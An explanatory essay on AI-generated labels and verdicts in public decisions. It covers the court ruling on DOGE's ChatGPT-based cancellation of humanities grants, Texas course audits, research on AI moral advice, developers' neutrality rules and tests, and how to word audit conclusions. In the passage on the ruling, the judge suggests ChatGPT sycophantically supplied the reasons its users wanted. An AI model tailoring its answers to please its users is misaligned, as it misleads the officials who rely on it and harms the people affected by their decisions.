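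McDonald noticed some of the bad reasons anyway. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if its rationale showed no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then sent the termination letters from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version said the grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so a scholar who lost a grant had no rationale to dispute.

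McMahon found that 1,057 grants ended because of the DEI label. The cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived. Hundreds of projects lost their money without a DEI label, so a "no" from ChatGPT gave a grant little protection. ChatGPT's answers may have changed few outcomes, but for the grants it classified as DEI, they gave DOGE written reasons that looked like the result of a review. In May 2025 DOGE announced on X that it had cancelled the grants and that future ones would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

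### What the court decided about AI

McMahon ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by discriminating against grantees for viewpoints it associated with DEI and for their perceived connection with the Biden administration. She found that it had also violated the Fifth Amendment by using race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to end, and that DOGE had no legal authority to end any of them. She ordered the government to rescind the termination notices but did not order it to pay out the money immediately. She accepted that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants, within the law.

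None of these grounds prohibits agencies from using AI to review grants. None depends on ChatGPT's mistakes either, so the government would have had the same constitutional problem even if ChatGPT had applied Fox's definition perfectly. The government argued that a court would have to check grant by grant whether the DEI label was correct, but McMahon replied that accuracy didn't matter because the label led to termination either way.

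She also wrote that it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to end grants and had supplied them. Such sycophancy is plausible, but she cites no test of the model, and the judgment doesn't depend on one. ChatGPT answered "no" for the West Texas veterans, so it didn't always find a connection. A model with no tendency to please its users could also have given many of the same answers to a question as broad as Fox's. Rerunning the 1,162 descriptions with a definition of DEI and a neutral question could test this.

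The ruling is much firmer about responsibility. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon compared this to a comedian's character whose excuse was that the devil made her do it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and the government couldn't name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She concluded that when the government adopts AI classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She needed this conclusion to reject the government's defence, so it is part of the legal reasoning.

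But it applies only to governments. A charity that publishes a model's accusation against a ministry isn't bound by the US Constitution, and its liability would depend on other law. The moral argument extends more easily to private groups. Whoever chooses the question, decides what the model reads and acts on the answer has had several chances to prevent a mistake. The model's developer may share the blame for some errors, but OpenAI could hardly have known which definition of DEI Fox had in mind.

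A higher court could still change the result. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on July 6, 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' separate appeal over closed NEH offices and programmes.

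### Course audits in Texas

In September 2025, conservative anger over a lesson on gender identity led to a professor's firing and a university president's resignation, and the Texas A&M University System, which has 12 universities, promised to audit its courses. On September 25, while the system was still testing its AI tool, chief strategy officer Korry Castillo asked the tool how many courses at one regional university discussed feminism. She got a different number each time she reworded the question, according to emails obtained by The Texas Tribune. Castillo told colleagues that either the tool was learning from her earlier queries or they needed to phrase their requests better. The deputy chief information officer warned of "an inherent risk of inaccuracy" that training could reduce but probably not remove.

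The phrase "discuss feminism" may also have been part of the problem. A course on Virginia Woolf could discuss feminism every week without using the word in its syllabus, while a survey of political thought might list it once and spend ten minutes on it. Differently worded prompts could count different courses. A better prompt might make the count stable, but the count would still depend on what the syllabus mentions. Philip Nichols, who studies technology in education at Baylor University, told the Tribune that finding a topic in a syllabus reveals nothing about how the professor teaches it.

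Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the Tribune, as a broader explanation, that these systems only predict the next word and don't reason or look at information. That can't fully explain the changing counts, because the language model that searched Santa Clara County's deeds for racial covenants was rarely wrong when it flagged one. It applied a narrow definition to one page at a time, whereas Castillo asked for a total.

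Texas A&M's officials have a reasonable case for the audit. They say students should get the course the catalogue describes. James Hallmark, the vice chancellor for academic affairs, told the regents that AI-assisted tools would examine course data under "consistent, evidence-based criteria". Twelve universities, each with its own committee, could easily treat identical courses differently, and shared criteria might prevent that. A spokesman, Chris Bryan, said people would make any decisions and that staff were testing whether the tool's answers were accurate and repeatable.

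But outsiders can't verify that criteria are consistent if they can't read them. The university system didn't give the Tribune its list of search terms, and Castillo told colleagues she would share terms in person or by phone rather than by email. Martin Peterson, a Texas A&M philosopher who studies the ethics of technology, said nobody had consulted the faculty, including the university's AI council. He opposes the audit but is somewhat open to using such a tool after proper preparation. The results could matter a great deal to professors, because the regents now require a university president to approve any course that could be seen as advocating "race and gender ideology".

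Administrators at Texas State University, which is not part of the A&M system, flagged 280 courses and told faculty to remove language that wasn't neutral. They also supplied a prompt that instructs an AI writing assistant to find language that signals advocacy or "ideological commitments" and to write three alternatives. The flagged courses included Freedom in America and Chinese-English Translation. The university wouldn't explain how it chose the courses or who wrote its standard of neutrality.

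Administrators suggested changing titles such as "Combating Racism in Healthcare" to ones like "Race and Public Health in America". The new title sounds more neutral, and a professor who wants to teach the evidence without campaigning might prefer it. But if the course still trains students to combat racism, the new title gives them less information about it. Text from a writing assistant can also look like an impartial editor's work, even though the administrators decided in advance what counted as advocacy. A university with the opposite politics could ask for revisions to language that "causes harm" to minority students and get equally confident results. Unlike the humanities grantees, the professors at Texas State could at least read the prompt and object to it.

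### Why numbers and tables persuade

Officials used numbers to make contested decisions look impersonal long before chatbots existed. The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". He argued that officials rely on strict numerical rules mostly when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to insist on their own judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, made its cost-benefit analysis more rigorous in the twentieth century when railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked it. British actuaries, who were more secure, told Parliament in the 1850s that no fixed formula could replace their professional judgment.

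Fox had political power but no standing as a judge of scholarship. A spreadsheet with a column of reasons let him present many of his choices as the result of a method. Porter's account doesn't fit him perfectly, because the Corps published its calculations and its opponents could attack them, while nobody outside DOGE had seen the prompt.

For *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry followed global indicators of human rights, violence against women and sex trafficking from the meetings where experts designed them to the reports that used them. The designers knew which definitions they had argued over and which data were poor. Readers further away saw a score or a ranking and treated it as a fact about a country. Merry also described "data inertia", the tendency to measure whatever the existing data allow. Fox had the same reason to use the short descriptions.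 They were already in the agency's spreadsheet, while the applications would have taken months to read.

Counting ChatGPT's "yes" answers turns them into a number, and "1,057 DEI grants" sounds like the result of a survey. Counting can be valuable when the definition is sound, and governments could more easily ignore the abuses that Merry studied if there were no figures. But a total looks equally precise whether the definition behind it was good, bad or missing.

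### Experiments on moral advice from AI

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested whether advice from a chatbot changes people's moral judgments. ChatGPT had given them contradictory answers about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers, then asked for their own judgment of a trolley dilemma. Some participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others read that it came from a moral adviser.

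In one study, a chatbot's moral advice shifted participants' judgments in the direction it recommended, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. In the version of the dilemma where someone has to push a man off a bridge, the advice reversed the majority view. 80% of participants said they would have given the same answer without the advice, but the answers they thought they would have given on their own also leaned towards it. An official who says he treats a model's label only as a starting point may therefore be sincere but mistaken. Fox testified that ChatGPT's answers were an "intermediary step".

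The same three researchers later compared advice that gave reasons with advice that gave none, in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). People followed both about equally, whether the advice came from a chatbot or a moral adviser. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. If people in an office respond the same way, weak rationales like those in Fox's spreadsheet might not put readers off as much as one would hope.

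Many people also think well of the advice itself. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues took 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column, and compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues found that their 299 participants, who didn't know who had written each moral evaluation, rated GPT-4's above people's on almost every measure.

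These ratings don't show that people are being fooled, because GPT-4o's advice may have been good. But the participants could read the advice in full, so they saw more of the reasoning than McDonald, who had a rationale of fewer than 120 characters. They also didn't have to wonder what the adviser had left unread.

People are warier when they know an adviser is a machine. Across four studies with 2,604 participants, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser. McDonald showed this wariness when he took the view that AI was the wrong tool for choosing grants, but he couldn't apply it to a column he didn't know ChatGPT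 had written.

So naming the source should make readers more careful, but Krügel and colleagues' first experiment suggests it won't remove the influence. All these studies used volunteers, and most used invented dilemmas or strangers' personal problems. A civil servant with a deadline and a long spreadsheet might defer more than the volunteers did, while one who knows the subject might defer less. McDonald, who knew the subject, questioned the reasons without knowing their source.

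### Human reviewers and logged prompts

Replacing ChatGPT with a committee would not necessarily have made the decisions less arbitrary. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 scientists reviewed 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, with several reviewers for each. There was essentially no agreement on how good a given application was. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so they were probably harder to tell apart than a typical batch. Even so, a scientist whose application narrowly failed could reasonably suspect bad luck.

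The people in the humanities case were no more consistent than the model. Fox's list of "Craziest Grants" was not based on ChatGPT's DEI classifications. McDonald, who insisted that he had made the final decisions, couldn't explain why a grant for encyclopedia entries on Virginia in the Revolutionary era was kept when others related to inclusiveness were cut.

ChatGPT's part in the process was also unusually easy to examine. The spreadsheet contained the prompt, the descriptions and the answers, so lawyers could compare the entries on Chinese American veterans and West Texas veterans and ask what the difference was. Some of the officials' messages were on Signal, which can delete messages automatically, and could not be recovered. Fox testified that the real work happened elsewhere, and McMahon found no proof that anyone had deleted messages to hide evidence. But the comparison still makes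 the model look better, because a person who rejects a grant after reading it for ten seconds may leave no record.

But a log only helps people who can get hold of it. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ruled in December 2025 that the record was incomplete. Most people whom an AI system labels will never have lawyers and a judge who orders the other side to hand over its spreadsheets. And an old log can't always be rerun exactly, since companies regularly replace their models.

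### Where the chain could have broken

Several ordinary precautions would have weakened the labels' authority, though they wouldn't all have changed the decisions:

| Safeguard | Humanities grants | Texas A&M audit |
|---|---|---|
| Define the term first | Would probably have cleared the Boston Pops, but not the Colfax documentary if Fox wrote the definition | Would have settled what counts as discussing feminism |
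| Record the prompt, the model and what it read beside each answer | Would have told McDonald that ChatGPT wrote the reasons from short descriptions | Would let regents see which question produced a count |
| Reword the question and ask again | Might have exposed unstable labels | Did expose an unstable count |
| Have someone with expertise check a random sample | Would have found misfit reasons early | Would show how many courses the search missed or wrongly included |
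| Let the people affected reply before a decision | Would have let scholars point to their applications | Would let professors explain what they teach |
| Give the final decision to someone free to reject the label | Could have saved the grants McDonald defended | Would depend on how free the universities' presidents are |

A historian could have read a random sample of 30 descriptions and rationales in an hour or two. If one in ten of ChatGPT's reasons was a misfit, the sample would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). The check would have helped only if somebody was willing to act on what she found.

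For the humanities grants, that was the biggest obstacle. McDonald had already found reasons that didn't fit, and DOGE overruled him. Better prompts would have given DOGE more convincing labels for cancellations that a court would still have found unlawful. The safeguards most likely to have changed the outcome were a chance for grantees to respond and an acting chairman who could refuse, because both gave power to other people. Letting the chairman refuse required no new rule, since the law already gave him authority over the grants.

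In Texas, Castillo interrupted this process by asking more than once and telling her colleagues that the numbers differed. Had she asked only once, the first number could have gone into a report to the regents, and nobody would have had a reason to doubt it. Sharing search terms by phone rules out that protection, but the audit can keep it if staff write down each query and the number it returned, and give professors both before anyone acts on the result.

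## How to word the conclusion

Whoever writes the conclusion for the regents or the city council can report only the facts, give a conditional verdict, describe the range of views and how much support each has, or publish the model's own judgment with its stated confidence. The table applies each of these four options to slavery in the United States, which almost everyone now condemns, and to reparations (payments to descendants of enslaved people), which divide the public. The confidence figures are invented.

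| Form | Slavery | Reparations |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | In 1860 US law allowed slaveholders to own almost 4 million people. | Congress has never compensated the descendants of enslaved people. |
| Conditional verdict | By the standard that nobody may own another person, slavery was unjust. | If a state must repair wrongs it enforced, even generations later, the US owes reparations. If only living wrongdoers owe anything, it doesn't. |
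| Range of views | Almost everyone today condemns slavery, though many Americans once defended it. | In a 2021 Pew survey, 30% of US adults favoured repayment in some form and 68% opposed it. |
| Model's own judgment | Slavery was unjust (confidence 99%). | The US owes reparations (confidence 70%). |

### Facts only

A report without a verdict leaves the moral decision to people who can be held accountable for it, such as a legislature or a council. Both sides of the reparations debate can use and check the report.

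The choice of facts can push a reader towards one side. In 1862 Congress paid slaveholders in Washington, D.C., up to $300 for each person it freed, and paid the freed people nothing for their labour. About 360,000 Union soldiers died in the war that ended slavery. A report that mentioned only the payments would help supporters of reparations, and one that mentioned only the soldiers' deaths would help opponents. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, warns that a machine can deceive people using only true facts. An auditor can reduce the problem by asking someone from each side which facts are missing.

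Leaving out the judgment that slavery was wrong is often harmless. A historian can write a whole book about the slave trade without saying so, and nobody will think she is defending it. The omission becomes a fault when someone asks directly whether slavery was unjust and gets a list of statutes in reply, as if the question were open.

### A conditional verdict

People who disagree about reparations can still agree on what follows from each standard. They can then argue about the standards, where most of their disagreement lies.

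The standard has to be more general than the case. "By the standard that the US should pay reparations, it should pay them" is true but useless. A standard that a state must repair the wrongs it enforced, however long ago, also covers the Loyalists whose estates American states confiscated during the Revolution. Someone who supports reparations but not payments to the Loyalists' descendants has to refine the standard, perhaps by pointing out that Britain compensated many Loyalists, or that the descendants of enslaved people suffered legal discrimination for another century.

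An auditor should write that slavery was unjust, without adding a condition such as "by the standard that nobody may own another person." The condition does harm because it implies that a reasonable reader might prefer some other standard, when no informed group today defends one that would permit slavery.

### A range of views

Describing who holds which view shows readers that a question is contested, which a single verdict can't do. It also protects people in the minority by keeping their reasons in the report.

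The main danger is false balance, presenting two positions as evenly matched when the evidence or informed opinion strongly favours one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff documented it in a 2004 study of four leading American newspapers. About 53% of the articles they sampled on global warming from 1988 to 2002 gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to it and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. A report that gave half its space to defenders of slavery would make the same mistake about a moral question.

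Giving each view space in proportion to its support avoids that mistake but creates another on divided questions. Going by the Pew figures, opponents of reparations would get more than twice as much space as supporters, even though a view's popularity doesn't measure the quality of its arguments. The proportions also depend on who is polled. In the same survey, 77% of Black adults and 18% of white adults favoured repayment.

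Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, proposes a different test, which he calls "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, the same percentage of people on each side should approve an answer, and that percentage should be as high as possible. People can approve an answer without agreeing with it, as long as they think it fairly includes their perspective. Suppose 90% of supporters and 40% of opponents of reparations approve one draft, while 62% of each group approve another. The average approval is 65% for the first draft and 62% for the second, but Stray's test favours the second because neither side can complain that it was written for the other.

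An auditor could run this test on a draft with a few dozen readers from each side. It would be a bad test for a report on slavery, because it would give the few people who still defend it as much influence over the wording as everyone else. Stray limits the test to controversial topics, so someone first has to decide which topics are controversial.

### The model's own judgment

Some users want a recommendation, and if a model leans towards one answer, a conclusion that leaves this out may mislead them more than one that states it. Newspaper columnists state their opinions openly, and readers take that into account.

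Readers can judge a columnist's opinion by the writer's name and record, and compare it with rival views on the next page. A widely used model may give the same opinion to millions of people, many of whom will see only a sentence pasted into a report. The confidence figure makes this worse, because nobody can check it against an outcome. On slavery, the figure is worse than useless, because "99%" suggests a 1% chance that slavery was acceptable.

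An auditor should give a plain verdict on slavery, but on reparations she should give conditional verdicts and describe fairly who supports each standard. To decide how to treat a new question, she can try to name a standard that gives the opposite answer and a substantial group of informed people who hold that standard today. She should look for such people outside her own political circle, since nearly everyone knows someone who thinks a divided question is settled. If she can't name both, she should state the verdict plainly.

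### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Chatbot developers have written rules for these choices. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of October 29, 2026 is the eighth, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article. Every principle in the Model Spec has a level of authority. No instruction in a conversation can override principles at the top level, called Root, but a user can override a User-level principle by explicitly asking.

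OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, but kept a strong default that models should approach questions objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. An auditor may therefore ask for a verdict by the standard of equal waits, but the model shouldn't take a director's side just because he sounds aggrieved.

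In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave more detailed guidance on moral questions. It said the model should generally present laws, norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance" on questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, but should "clearly state these are wrong" when asked whether slavery should be legal or genocide is justified. OpenAI also warned against "false neutrality" where there was no moral ambiguity, and against refusing to discuss a polarising topic, which it considered an agenda in itself. It conceded that the principle might be controversial because a model could stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong.

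Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version philosophically and practically similar to its predecessor. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The examples from 2025 have the same weakness. Slavery and euthanasia are easy to classify, but it is much less clear how OpenAI would have classified a county's duty to repair the effects of racial covenants.

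OpenAI gives two reasons for its caution. *Our approach to the model spec* argues that if OpenAI's models obeyed instructions only when the company thought them good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The new Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also warns about a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". Both reasons concern which instructions a model follows rather than how it words an audit, but they count against letting a model announce what a county owes.

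Anthropic relies less on rules. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) describes the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 as an 84-page document meant to instil "good judgment" and "ethical character" in Claude. On even-handedness, Anthropic compares Claude to "a judge, a mediator, or a civil servant" who serves people across deep divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence applies mainly where "reasonable, informed people disagree" because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic adds that none of this licenses "false balance, or cowardice about uncomfortable truths".

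So both companies separate settled questions from divided ones, and both leave most of the sorting to the model. They differ on whether a model should admit to having a view. A 2025 sample answer from OpenAI to a question about affirmative action begins "I don't have any opinions on that". Anthropic lets Claude decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic's wording is safer for an auditor, because a model that answers the same way in 50 runs out of 50 has a lean, even if it says it has no opinion.

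### The US order on "ideological neutrality"

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. Its "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

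The Office of Management and Budget issued the procurement guidance in December 2025. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts for language models and obtain basic documents from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. The guidance relies mainly on disclosure and doesn't set a minimum score for models.

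The order responded to a real failure. In 2024 Google's image generator produced pictures of America's founders and of Vikings with the wrong race or sex, which is a plain factual error. But the only dogma the order names belongs to one political side, and its description of DEI includes the concept of "systemic racism". To be historically accurate, a report on racial covenants has to explain that private developers, county recorders and federal mortgage insurers all helped keep people out of homes because of their race. It is less clear whether a vendor could safely let its model call this systemic racism. The order's exception for judgments that the user prompts would probably cover an agency that asked for a verdict by a named standard, which is another reason to name one.

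A sharper conflict concerns hidden instructions. OpenAI lets a developer build an application that argues from one perspective, and in 2025 it acknowledged that the person using the application might not know this. In its example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a company sold such an application to a federal agency and kept the instruction secret, it would follow OpenAI's rule but apparently break the order's. The order's rule is better for audits, because a reader can allow for a perspective only if she knows about it.

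The order governs federal purchases, so a newspaper, a charity or a city council can use whatever model it likes. The developers' documents also don't guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test in which models received 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. The prompts in each pair made the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model had engaged with both requests equally well. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing arguments, which was 46% for Opus 4.1 and 28% for Sonnet 4.5.

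A model can therefore write equally good one-sided essays for both sides and rarely mention a counterargument in either. Such essays may suit a debating student, but an auditor needs the counterargument in the same document as the verdict, so the lower figures matter more to her. Anthropic's own model did the grading, although the company also tried other graders, including GPT-5, and published the test so that others could rerun it.

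A month earlier, OpenAI had tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to emotionally charged and from liberal to conservative. A grading model looked for five faults, including stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and escalating a user's slant. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its predecessors. The models were close to objective on neutral questions and most biased on charged ones, and strongly charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed political bias. Most of those answers were about recipes, code and other nonpolitical subjects, which makes the low figure less impressive.

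Both tests cover models that have since been replaced, and neither covers audit reports. They also reward symmetry, which is the wrong goal for a settled question, since a model that defended slavery as ably as it condemned it would count as even-handed. An auditor can adapt the method to matched cases, such as the two colleges that cancelled speakers, by comparing the verbs in a model's conclusions. If the model writes that the progressive college "declined to host" its speaker but the Baptist college "silenced" one, she has found a bias she can correct in the text.

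### Approximating neutrality

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no amount of testing will make a model fully neutral, because its training texts, the people who trained it and the way users question it all bring in political leanings. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, since silence about a practice can help whoever benefits from it. People also disagree about what neutrality is. A supporter of reparations may think a neutral report has to begin with slavery, while an opponent may think it has to begin with the people who would pay.

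Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight techniques, including refusing, presenting several reasonable views, disclosing a model's bias, and letting people choose among models with different leanings. Each has a drawback. For example, refusing is safe but unhelpful, and people who can choose a model could end up with the one that flatters them.

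An auditor can approximate neutrality even if perfect neutrality doesn't exist, because seeing that one draft is more neutral than another doesn't require a perfectly neutral sentence. "Inspectors reached the north 30 days later" is more neutral than "inspectors abandoned the north", because the director and the tenants could both sign it. Stray's approval test turns this kind of comparison into a measurement. The impossibility argument does rule out the claim, common in reports, that a finding is neutral because a machine made it.

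### Standards of proof

United Nations fact-finding missions have long had to word serious accusations without the powers of a court. They usually can't compel witnesses to appear, and governments often refuse them entry. Most adopt a standard of proof, a rule about how strong the evidence must be before they state something as a finding. The usual standard is "reasonable grounds to believe", which requires less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The mission on Myanmar, which reported in 2018, considered this standard met when it had enough reliable information, consistent with other information, for an ordinarily prudent person to conclude that an event had happened.

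The UN-sponsored Truth Commission for El Salvador went further in 1993 and graded its findings on three levels. It made no specific finding when the evidence fell below the lowest level. The last column applies this scale to the deeds in Santa Clara County.

| Level of evidence | Meaning | Claim about a deed |
|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming | Conclusive or highly convincing | A county lawyer has read the deed and confirmed a racial covenant. |
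| Substantial | Very solid | The model flagged the deed, but no lawyer has read it yet. |
| Sufficient | More evidence for the finding than against it | A vague clause was probably meant to exclude people by race, judging by the developer's other deeds. |

"The county owes redress" does not belong in this table. A newly discovered letter from the developer could move the vague clause from "sufficient" to "overwhelming", but no letter could do that for the claim about redress while people disagree about whether institutions inherit the guilt of dead officials. Writing that there are "reasonable grounds to believe" the county owes redress would present a choice between values as a conclusion drawn from evidence.

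Conclusions by UN missions, such as "there are reasonable grounds to believe that crimes against humanity took place", are closer to conditional moral verdicts than to graded ones, although they sound graded. International law defines a crime against humanity, and the mission grades the evidence for each part of the definition. The definition contains words that need judgment, such as "widespread" and "inhumane", so a mission can be unsure of the facts or of how the law applies to them. In 2022 the UN human rights office wrote that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang "may constitute" crimes against humanity. A reader can't tell from "may" which kind of doubt the office had. An auditor should express doubt about the facts in the sentence that reports them, and doubt about the standard in a separate sentence.

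### A model report

The report below applies all this to the racial covenants. The details of the deeds come from the search of the county's archive, but the 40 test runs are invented. The report covers whether the covenants were unjust and whether the county owes redress for them.

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Facts | About 7,500 deeds in Santa Clara County, dating from 1907 to 1974, contain a clause barring people from property because of their race. County lawyers have confirmed more than 4,500. Private developers wrote many of the clauses, and the county recorded the deeds. |
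| Standard | (a) Nobody may shut people out of a home because of their race. (b) A public body that helped to carry out a wrong must help to repair it, even after the officials involved have died. |
| Verdict | The covenants were unjust. By standard (b), the county owes redress. |
| Dissenting standards | On injustice, none with substantial informed support today. On redress: if only those who wrote the covenants are responsible, the county owes nothing. If redress requires identifiable victims, it owes nothing until someone identifies them. |
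| Confidence | In a check of 200 flagged deeds, 99% contained a covenant. The number of covenants the search missed is unknown. Without a named standard, models called the covenants unjust in 40 of 40 runs and said that the county owed redress in 23 of 40. |
| Method | One language model searched 5.2 million pages, and county staff reviewed the results. Two others answered the moral questions. The appendix lists the models, dates, prompts and all 80 answers. |
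| Right of reply | The county and a group representing excluded families received this draft 30 days before publication. Their replies appear in full beside the verdict. |

The statement of facts uses only words that both sides would accept. "Barring people because of their race" describes the clauses, whereas "racist deeds" would introduce the verdict too early. It also includes who did what, because the argument over redress depends on the county's role.

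Both standards can apply to other cases. Standard (b), for example, would also cover a city that helped to seize a church's land. A reader can therefore test whether she really accepts the standard by imagining a victim she has less sympathy for.

The verdict on injustice is unconditional because informed people today scarcely dispute standard (a). They do dispute standard (b), so the verdict on redress is conditional on it. Making both verdicts conditional would make the injustice of the covenants look like a matter of taste, while making neither conditional would make the county's debt look as certain as the injustice.

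A county supervisor who opposes redress would recognise her own argument in the dissenting standards. Including them also makes the author look for such an argument. The line should contain only standards that real people defend, since inventing an opponent is another kind of false balance.

The confidence line separates the evidence about what the county did from the evidence about the moral verdict. The count of 23 out of 40 runs shows that the answer is unstable. It does not mean there is a 58% probability that the county owes anything. A more cautious author might move the run counts to the appendix, where fewer readers would mistake them for a vote.

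The method line lets someone repeat the work or at least see what the models read, which the acting chairman in the humanities grant case could not do.

American government auditors must obtain responsible officials' views and include them in their reports. The model report gives the families the same right to respond, because the verdict concerns them as much as it concerns the county. A reply can also change the report's factual findings. For example, the county might show that state law left the recorder no power to refuse a properly signed deed, which would weaken the claim that the county helped carry out the wrong.

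### Readers who keep only the headline

All this care may be wasted if the headline is "AI finds county owes reparations". S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in a very large sample of Facebook posts, people shared about three-quarters of the news links without clicking on them. Most readers of an audit will never see its table, and a politician who wants the verdict without its condition can easily leave the condition out.

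The auditor can't prevent that, but she can make an honest headline the easiest to write. "7,500 deeds barred buyers by race" and "The covenants were unjust" need no condition, so she can put them at the top of the press release. She can then introduce redress with "Whether the county owes redress depends on whether institutions inherit responsibility". An editor who shortens that sentence is more likely to produce a question than a false verdict.

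In a spreadsheet, the column heading serves as a headline. Once someone copies a column called "Unjust?" into another file, readers can't tell which standard the AI applied, so a heading that states the standard, such as "Broke 10-day limit?" or "Unequal waits?", is better.

Some conditional verdicts will still do serious damage when people repeat them without the condition. If a named clerk could lose her job or face threats over the words "AI finds clerk complicit", the auditor should publish the facts and leave out the verdict on the clerk. The auditor would be less candid about a contested question, but the clerk could still respond to the facts.
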